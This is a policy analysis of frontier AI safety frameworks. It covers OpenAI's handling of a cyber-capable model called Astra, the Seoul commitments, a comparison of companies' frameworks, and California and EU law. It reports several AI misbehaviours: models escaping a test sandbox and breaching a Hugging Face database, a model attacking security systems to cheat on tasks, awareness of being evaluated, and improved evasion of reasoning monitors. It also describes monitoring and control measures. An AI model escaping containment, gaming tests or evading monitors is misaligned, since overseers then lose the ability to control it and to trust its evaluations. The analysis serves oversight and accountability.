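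Outsiders could read OpenAI's test results and try to break the safeguards themselves, but had no way to find out whether the model had crossed the High threshold, because a company that treats a model as High never has to determine whether it is. For the public, this uncertainty mattered less than the safeguards. Anthropic had left the same question open for Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. The framework was harder to apply this time. Its requirement for safeguards against a misbehaving model before large-scale internal use has no exceptions, but its description of the danger behind that requirement refers to models that combine hacking skill with the ability to work alone for long periods. The requirement could therefore cover every model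 at High in cybersecurity, or only those that are also highly autonomous. The first reading seems more natural, and the ambiguity soon mattered because critics alleged that the release had broken California law.

### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests over the previous few days and the opinions of experts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that the assessment was preliminary and not a classification.

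OpenAI used the wording of the rule-out standard but did not apply its consequences. A company bound by that standard would have treated Astra as Critical from that day, which under OpenAI's framework would have meant halting development unless the company had already specified the safeguards. OpenAI instead placed Astra between High and Critical. The framework has a similar provision, which requires additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical.

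OpenAI introduced such safeguards by isolating the environments where it tested Astra, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and improving the encryption of its weights. It also added automated monitors that read the model's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent and could call in security staff. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

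This seems a reasonable reading of the text, but outsiders had to take almost all of it on trust. They could not use Astra, and OpenAI had not published the test results or said how much of its work had stopped. They could judge only the speed of the announcement, which was impressive for a company disclosing something awkward about a product it wanted to sell. OpenAI also said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model.

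### The training pause and the promised rewrite

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had gone further. It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

In July, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* used the incident to argue that models can be dangerous long before release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to a new aircraft crashing on bystanders during a test flight. The criticism also applies to the Preparedness Framework,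 which requires most of the safeguards for a High model only when OpenAI releases it.

OpenAI largely accepted the point, writing that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities and that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it.

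The new monitoring rules are more exact than anything in the framework. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

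Outsiders cannot see most of this. OpenAI did not say when the pause began or ended, and a company can stop one kind of training while its researchers continue others. However, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, described a rule that staff would notice. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, she said that people could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, "as long as it takes".

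Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. OpenAI was less definite in its own announcement, saying that it "will evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release but giving no date.

### Declaring Astra Critical

On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Its evidence included Astra's score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen these flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. During the test, it also found and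 used two previously unknown flaws.

Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It built one attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account complete control of the system.

The definition refers to "many" well-protected critical systems, and OpenAI described successes against only a few. It could have used this gap to argue that Astra was still at High. In theory, a developer that judges whether its own condition has been met would be tempted to do so with a valuable model waiting for release, and OpenAI deserves some credit for deciding otherwise.

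The same theory also suggests looking at what OpenAI gave up. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient in the same announcement, so the classification did not delay the release further. OpenAI had made its main sacrifice earlier, when it delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks.

#### Did OpenAI follow the halt rule?

The rule required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In its announcement, OpenAI said the safeguards for a model like Astra had to "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in critical systems, and had to quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. These requirements may be the missing Critical standard, but OpenAI did not call them that, add them to the framework, or say how reliable the safeguards had to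 be.

The order of events makes compliance harder to judge. OpenAI restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical and described the safeguards such a model needs. OpenAI says it restarted the run only after the new security requirements were in place. If so, it may have specified the standard internally before restarting. The framework requires OpenAI only to specify a standard and does not mention publishing it.

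OpenAI can therefore claim to have followed the text, and outsiders can neither confirm nor refute this. The case against OpenAI is stronger on its forecast, because it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical but had not published an update when Astra did. A promise to publish the standard before continuing would have been about as easy to write and much easier to check.

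#### The evidence for the safeguards

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further layers, including classifiers and account monitoring, are supposed to catch the requests that Astra does not refuse. But OpenAI's announcement did not give the figure that matters most to a defender, which is how often a request gets past every layer.

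OpenAI based a test of the model's own behaviour on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of tests in which OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards, while Astra never tried.

A perfect score is less reassuring if the model knows it is being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi wrote that Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without mentioning this in its reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in *How we measure alignment* but disputes the usual conclusion. In one of its studies, models that reasoned a lot about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, and models that did better in the tests tended to do better in real use. These results support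 using such tests to compare models, but they are much weaker evidence that a model with a score of zero is safe.

#### A staged release

The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards met this condition, and began releasing the model on 3 September. It initially limited the model's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned other users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI did not report the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation in its announcement of 1 September.

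After Astra's release, outsiders could try the public version, and OpenAI had promised a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards. Other organisations have since provided some evidence about Astra's hacking ability. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security work, and rated it Critical. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. Mozilla's judgement helps outsiders check whether the ability is real, but not whether the safeguards work. According to the same article, independent verification was limited.

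### Has a new version appeared?

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework. In late September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The latest announcements on its *Safety* page on 10 November did not include one. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol later that month still used the High and Critical levels, and rated both models Critical in cybersecurity.

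OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in AI self-improvement, the first time it had given that rating to a model it was releasing. The 2025 text specifies only protection against theft for this rating, but OpenAI again did more, increasing its monitoring and checking the model's alignment. thezvi praised the company for admitting that the model had reached this level, but doubted that the precautions would be enough when they mattered most.

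His sharpest criticism was about monitoring. OpenAI reported that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and he saw no plan to fix this. If the trend continues, it will weaken one of the main safeguards OpenAI used to justify releasing a Critical model. OpenAI responds that during training and before release, it measures how easily monitors can read a model's reasoning, and that it studies what affects this. That is a plan for detecting the problem, but OpenAI has not said how bad the results would have to be before it held a model back.

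### Reviews at three stages

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) is the fullest public account of OpenAI's current practice. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. This answers much of the criticism that followed the Hugging Face incident, because a model must now pass a review before OpenAI's own employees use it for practical work.

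Some of the rules are specific enough that someone inside the company, at least, could recognise a breach. OpenAI believes it should train frontier models without live internet access, and it has cut the research computers off from the internet. It monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. It also has teams of its strongest models continually trying to escape, so that it can find weaknesses first.

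Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds details from the same announcement. Once employees start using a model, it may have access to the internet, Slack and the company's code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and live monitoring. Control Room, a system OpenAI built to speed up interventions, can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also disclosed that it halted training and testing for 11 days after another containment failure in September.

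The decision to let a model advance is much less clearly defined. OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access, but gives no score or maximum failure rate. It says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, the group receives a report on every covered model before release, so "may" would weaken the requirement if it applied to those decisions too. The word might refer only to the many smaller decisions that the 2025 framework didn't cover. OpenAI should say which decisions it means.

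OpenAI has also left open what evidence it requires during training. It wrote in September that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument about risk based on evidence, but OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal, an "aspirational north star". Its later account of how it measures alignment said that signs of misbehaviour during training inform decisions about whether to continue, but again did not specify how many signs would stop a run.

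OpenAI has a reasonable defence of this vagueness. No set of tests can cover every situation, and an environment that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A fixed pass mark could therefore become easier to meet just as it became less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute agrees in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that dangers now emerge during development. OpenAI could address this by publishing a provisional pass mark for each generation of models and explaining any changes. Anthropic's dated goals show that a company can publicly revise a target without claiming that the original was right.

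Outside assessors could make up for some of the missing detail. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards during training and internal use. Depending on the assessment, they may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. They can therefore check the underlying results as well as OpenAI's summary of them.

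thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September, which was access equal to an employee's. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, and said that each assessor's access depends on what the evaluation needs.

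Apollo's six-person team will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports on whether training encouraged models to work against the company and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

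## The Seoul commitments: how much detail each company published

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks. Only three frontier developers had one at the time, including Google DeepMind, which had released its first version four days earlier. The sixteen also included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, and smaller developers such as France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Abu Dhabi's G42.

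### What the companies promised

Under the Seoul commitments, each company undertook to publish a framework for severe risks by the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025 (text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. The company would explain how it had chosen the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate. According to a note at the end of the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

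The companies also committed not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the thresholds. They made no exception for cases where rivals are careless. However, the note lets a company define its thresholds using any "relevant risk factors", which it could argue include its competitors' models.

The signatories could also change their approach as the science developed, as long as they gave their reasons publicly. This covers the pause commitment, so a company that drops its halt rule and explains why, as Anthropic did in February 2026, can argue that it is still complying with the commitments.

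The companies promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It's unclear whether the quoted phrase applies to both exceptions or only to commercial information. If it applies only to commercial information, any increase in risk, however small, would justify withholding details. Either way, the company judges whether an exception applies. It should still share the details it withholds from the public with trusted parties such as its home government, but only "as appropriate".

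### Twelve of twenty

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows that more companies joined the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began. MLex (2025) reported a significant increase in Chinese signatories. The list now has twenty signatories, and METR counted frameworks from twelve of them in December 2025.

A March 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists seven signatories that had published nothing. NVIDIA published soon afterwards, but 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI still had not when METR updated the list. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices.

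The number of frameworks rose from three to twelve in less than a year. The summit probably set a public deadline that made companies do work they would otherwise have put off, although some might have published anyway.

A company that published nothing could say that the commitments cover only models at least as capable as the most advanced, and that it has none. That would explain why it had no test results to report, but not why it missed a deadline it had agreed to. In Dye's model, managers benefit from staying silent because outsiders don't know whether they have anything to disclose, but these companies signed commitments that told everyone they would have something to disclose.

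### Halt rules and the power to change them

The signatories had agreed to stop both development and deployment in the extreme case. By METR's count, only six of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Anthropic has since withdrawn its pause commitment. METR recorded whether a provision existed, not how strong it was, and some of the provisions are minimal.

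The frameworks of the other seven companies show how far the signatories diverged. The table gives their terms as of December 2025.

| Company | Capability thresholds | If safeguards fall short | Changing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Four levels, based on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" | Pauses development and deployment | Discusses improvements every six months; publishes changes "where appropriate" |
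| Amazon | Critical abilities in weapons, cyberattacks and AI research | Does not deploy | Reviews at least once a year |
| G42 | Dangerous abilities in biology and cyberattacks | Restricts deployment or pauses development, depending on which safeguard is missing | Executives approve changes; outsiders review the text every year |
| Magic | Illustrative levels, plus a coding score of 50 percent that triggers fuller testing | Halts development if the tests are not ready; may pause if they show danger | Board approves, with outside advice |
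| NVIDIA | None by METR's count | Has "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" | Reviews regularly |
| Naver | None by METR's count | Should not deploy | Updates continuously |
| Cohere | None by METR's count | No halt rule by METR's count | Updates as practices develop |

The verbs in a commitment matter as much as its provisions. Microsoft writes that it "will pause", which an outsider could hold it to. NVIDIA writes only that it has a way of pausing, which could be true even if the company never used it.

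Magic's coding score is the easiest of these thresholds to check. Magic uses it to decide when to start testing for danger, not to measure danger itself. That is a sensible use for an exact number that might turn out to be wrong. Magic can also raise the threshold if evidence emerges that more capable models are safe. G42 promises to define a more advanced threshold once a model reaches the current one. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023 and dropped it shortly before it was due.

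Of the update clauses that METR quotes, only Anthropic's promises to publish a change before it takes effect.

### Google DeepMind: safeguards that depend on everyone else

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is much more detailed than most of these, but it leaves Google a lot of freedom in how to apply it. It calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and recommends a level of security against theft for each one. A model that misses the recommended level can still be acceptable if Google judges its security adequate on other grounds, such as matching the security of other models with similar abilities.

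Google applies the same reasoning to misuse. It considers the added risk of releasing a model low if similarly capable models are already public and have few safeguards. Google makes this argument part of an ordinary review, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI put it in escape clauses. The review of misuse safeguards applies only to external release, so Google can continue to develop a model that fails it and use that model internally.

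Google explains the emphasis on other companies in the framework's introduction, writing that some safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Google is partly right. Suppose Google and two other companies have equally capable models, and a thief has an independent 30 percent chance of stealing each one. The chance of at least one theft is about 66 percent. If Google reduced its own risk to 3 percent, the overall chance would fall only to about 52 percent.

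But if Google were the only company with such a model, the same work would reduce the chance of a theft from 30 percent to 3 percent. The argument is therefore weakest when Google is ahead, which is also when its decisions matter most. Google could address this by promising to meet its recommended level whenever it has a clear lead. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay when it is well ahead is roughly similar.

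Google tightened one sentence in version 3.1. Version 3.0, which METR quotes, introduced the conditions for accepting a dangerous model with "if, for example". Google has deleted "for example", so the conditions now read as requirements, although Google itself still judges whether a model meets them.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member, calls the new version an improvement overall. Google added lower thresholds, which prompt action at "significant" rather than "severe" harm, and stronger security against insiders. The reviewer mainly criticised Google for not explaining the difference between significant and severe harm, and for not saying who could block a release or what would happen if staff disagreed.

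#### The warning about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early warning mark for cyberattacks. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months and had sped up its work on safeguards. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, welcomed the disclosure but called it "chilling" that Google alone had set the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided how to respond.

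The warning was useful because outsiders learned that a condition might soon be met, which they rarely do from a framework alone. The objection is that under version 3.1, Google may respond to an alert by moving the warning mark if it thinks the model is still far from the critical level. That makes sense when a test has become too easy, but a company eager to release a model could do the same thing, so Google should publish each change along with the result that prompted it.

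Publishing late would also make such a warning much less useful. The Seoul signatories agreed to report their models' capabilities and limitations, but set no deadline. A company can therefore release a model one month and its safety report the next without missing an agreed deadline, even though the public couldn't read the report before the model came out.

### Meta: a firm promise with a narrow condition

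Meta's framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, contains one of the firmest promises of any signatory. Meta "will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. However, a model reaches that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to a catastrophe, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network.

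The word "uniquely" could exempt Meta from stopping whenever it is slightly behind a rival. If a rival has already released a model that can carry out the same attack, Meta's model may no longer be unique, however dangerous it is. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise Meta in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* for defining risk relative to existing capabilities instead of by absolute harm. Meta's lower threshold, High, does not contain the word. Meta says it will not release a model that significantly helps someone towards one of these scenarios, so it would still have to withhold the model even if a rival were ahead.

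Meta's procedure for the critical level is better than its definition. Meta pauses development as soon as a model appears to enable a catastrophic scenario, then investigates whether anything else would still prevent the catastrophe. If nothing would, development stays paused until Meta has adequate safeguards. Like the rule-out standard, this puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

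If Meta finds another barrier, it adds new scenarios to the framework and assesses the model again. It would then be changing its thresholds while still assessing the model. The new scenarios might be more accurate, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether Meta had improved the thresholds or only made them harder to reach.

### xAI: exact numbers and weak verbs

xAI went furthest in giving figures. By December 2025, it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie.

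Anyone with the test results could check a model against these limits, which most frameworks don't make possible. But the first limit measures how well the model refuses, not what information it could give if it didn't, so it is a poor guide to what a thief could do with the weights. The second is very lenient, since a model that was dishonest in 49 percent of cases would pass.

xAI hedges heavily about emergencies. If it determined that running a system would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe, it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". This is permission to do something xAI could do anyway. Even after concluding that its system was making a catastrophe more likely without justification, it would not have promised to switch the system off.

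xAI's record also shows that a number can disappear. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, did not include them. xAI hadn't adopted the draft, so it broke no rule in force, but readers lost the thresholds just after they would have started to matter. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, despite having committed to share its evaluation results.

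### What the scores measure

Stelling and colleagues mostly work at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions. One researcher gave each initial score, from 0 to 100 percent, and others checked it for consistency.

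| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since the other industries had decades to develop their practices. A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 51 percent, which is a more useful comparison. The gap is widest in governance, where the typical company scores 20 percent and the best existing answers would score 75 percent. Companies can name a risk officer or arrange an audit without a scientific breakthrough, so uncertainty about AI is a poor excuse for that gap. G42's third place calls for some caution because, as the study discloses, SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

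The study gives specific commitments higher scores, so "we will" scores higher than "we may consider", and Google lost marks for phrases such as "if deemed necessary". That is largely why Meta finished just ahead of Google. By contrast, AI Lab Watch, which also looks at what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues report that Google also ranks ahead of Meta in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, another broad rating.

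Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the SaferAI scores barely measure whether companies keep their commitments. They take each framework at face value, so a company can earn credit for a promise it later ignores. They also check whether a process exists but not whether it is any good, so a company could score well with a threshold set too high to catch anything. The scores also don't reflect later changes, such as Anthropic's withdrawal of the pause commitment in its top-scoring framework.

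The scoring can also miss details that matter to an outsider. Stelling and colleagues write that no company gives a measurable limit for its safeguards, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks. But xAI's limit on answers to restricted questions looks very much like a measurable limit, though a weak one.

A score for follow-through would be harder to produce because most conditional commitments have not come due. A rater could start with the promises that have, checking whether the company published its framework by the Paris summit, released the test results it promised with each model, and explained why when it removed a threshold. These checks would cover only a small part of each framework, but a company couldn't improve its score just by choosing stronger verbs.

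### Telling legitimate secrecy from evasion

Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. A full description of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief, and a list of the dangerous biology questions a model can answer could help someone trying to build a weapon. Competitors could learn from the size and timing of a training run. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”? (2025)* suggests that companies could share such details publicly or only with trusted partners. Its examples include a run's expected dates and computing power, the kinds of data involved and the expected capability level.

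Each of these reasons applies to some parts of a framework more than others. A thief gains little from knowing the threshold at which a company would stop training, or who has the authority to stop it, so security is an unconvincing reason to leave these details out. Commercial secrecy is not much more convincing, because several competitors have published theirs.

Companies also differed in how much they disclosed about security. Amazon described its protections over nearly three pages and named its encryption standards, according to Stelling and colleagues. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", and Naver described no protections at all. A company that wants to disclose less than Amazon could publish only the result it aims for. G42 states such a result alongside a detailed description of its security measures. It wants even a state-backed group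 to be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Publishing that standard lets outsiders compare it with an auditor's verdict while revealing almost nothing useful to a thief.

Readers can also check whether a company admits that it is withholding something. If the company marks a redaction and gives a reason, readers know what to ask about, and they can use the Seoul text to ask which trusted party has seen the missing part. A company with a real security concern can name a government body or an outside tester and let it confirm that the material exists.

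Timing can also reveal evasion. The date of a training run may be sensitive beforehand but is much less so once the model is on sale, so a company with a commercial reason for secrecy should be able to say when that reason will expire. Secrecy is harder to justify when a company publishes a test result for several models and then stops, because the test questions are as sensitive as they were before and the most obvious possible change is in the score.

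## Laws that make published commitments enforceable

Before 2026, no US law specifically required frontier developers to write a safety framework or follow one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, changed this when it took effect on 1 January 2026. The European Union and New York have also adopted rules. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, its safety statements also became more fully subject to older laws that protect investors.

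### California: write a framework and follow it

SB 53 followed a failed attempt at stricter regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and then asked a group of experts to help design a policy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the companies. In the findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators say that they want more transparency, but that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care".

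The law's main duties fall on companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *California § 22757.12* (2025), reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the company sets its thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages the risks of using models internally.

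The law does not specify where a threshold should be or what a company must do when a model crosses it. A company could therefore comply by publishing a very modest framework. But once it publishes a rule, breaking that rule is unlawful, which was not true of the Seoul commitments.

SB 53 also covers smaller disasters than most companies had planned for. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

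SB 53 requires a company to review its framework every year. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, so it can change a rule before explaining why. Kydland and Prescott proposed a delay before a new rule takes effect, but SB 53 does not require one.

The law requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model. The Seoul signatories had set themselves no such deadline.

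SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. It also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The duty to follow the framework has no such exception, so an honest mistake about what the framework requires could still be a violation.

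Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years.

Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. *Explainer Landmark laws for AI transparency* gives a maximum of $10 million for repeated violations, but the enacted law has no such tier. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The fine alone would hardly deter a company from releasing a valuable model, although a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might.

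According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. The version legislators passed in June would also have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the agreed amendments brought the law much closer to California's. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

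### Europe: define the next tier and estimate when it will arrive

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from their most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

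The safety chapter is more specific than SB 53 about what belongs in a framework. For each systemic risk, a signatory must normally define measurable tiers based on what models can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, and the framework must outline the safeguards that each tier would require. Anthropic's promise in 2023 to define ASL-4 later would not have satisfied this rule. OpenAI's 2025 framework would not satisfy it on its own either, because it gave no examples of safeguards for Critical models. Either company could give the Commission a separate document that fills the gap.

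Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or forecasts made jointly with other companies. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose a developer's best model is at the second of four tiers for cyberattacks. The developer might estimate a 20 percent chance of reaching the third tier within six months and a 60 percent chance within a year. If it built a third-tier model after three months, it would not be breaking a promise. But the Commission could ask why its safeguards were not ready, and compare its later estimates with what happened.

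Conditional commitments usually contain no dates, so a company can put off preparing for a threshold that seems distant. A written forecast of when it will reach the threshold makes the delay harder to excuse. But the forecast is also useful to competitors and investors, so the company has a reason to keep it private.

The code largely allows this. Signatories give the Commission the full framework, but they publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it. The public may therefore never see the dates. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the safety chapter, shows outsiders what such a framework could contain. It is written as if by an imaginary developer, with placeholders for some sections.

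The code also limits a company's freedom to choose which risks its framework covers. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, but the code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $35 billion, roughly what thezvi reports for Anthropic, the maximum would be just over $1 billion. The fines are for breaches of the Act, so a missed forecast would not justify one.

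### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the release broke the law. Fortune (2026) reported the group's argument, which depends on the Preparedness Framework being the document that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow.

The dispute was over the framework's requirement for safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. The Midas Project read the requirement as applying to every model rated High in cybersecurity. It said OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High but did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

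OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intention in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on indirect ones.

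The Midas Project's reading is closer to the text, but OpenAI's fits the framework's purpose better, because a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer opportunities to cause the harm the framework describes. A court would have to decide how much weight to give that purpose. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for safety frameworks.

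OpenAI may have a stronger defence. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* confirms that the company treated the model as High only as a precaution, without determining that it was over the threshold. OpenAI may therefore have owed none of the High safeguards, and a penalty would punish it for taking some precautions when it could legally have taken fewer. But the card also describes the company as "activating the associated safeguards", which a reader could reasonably take to mean all of them.

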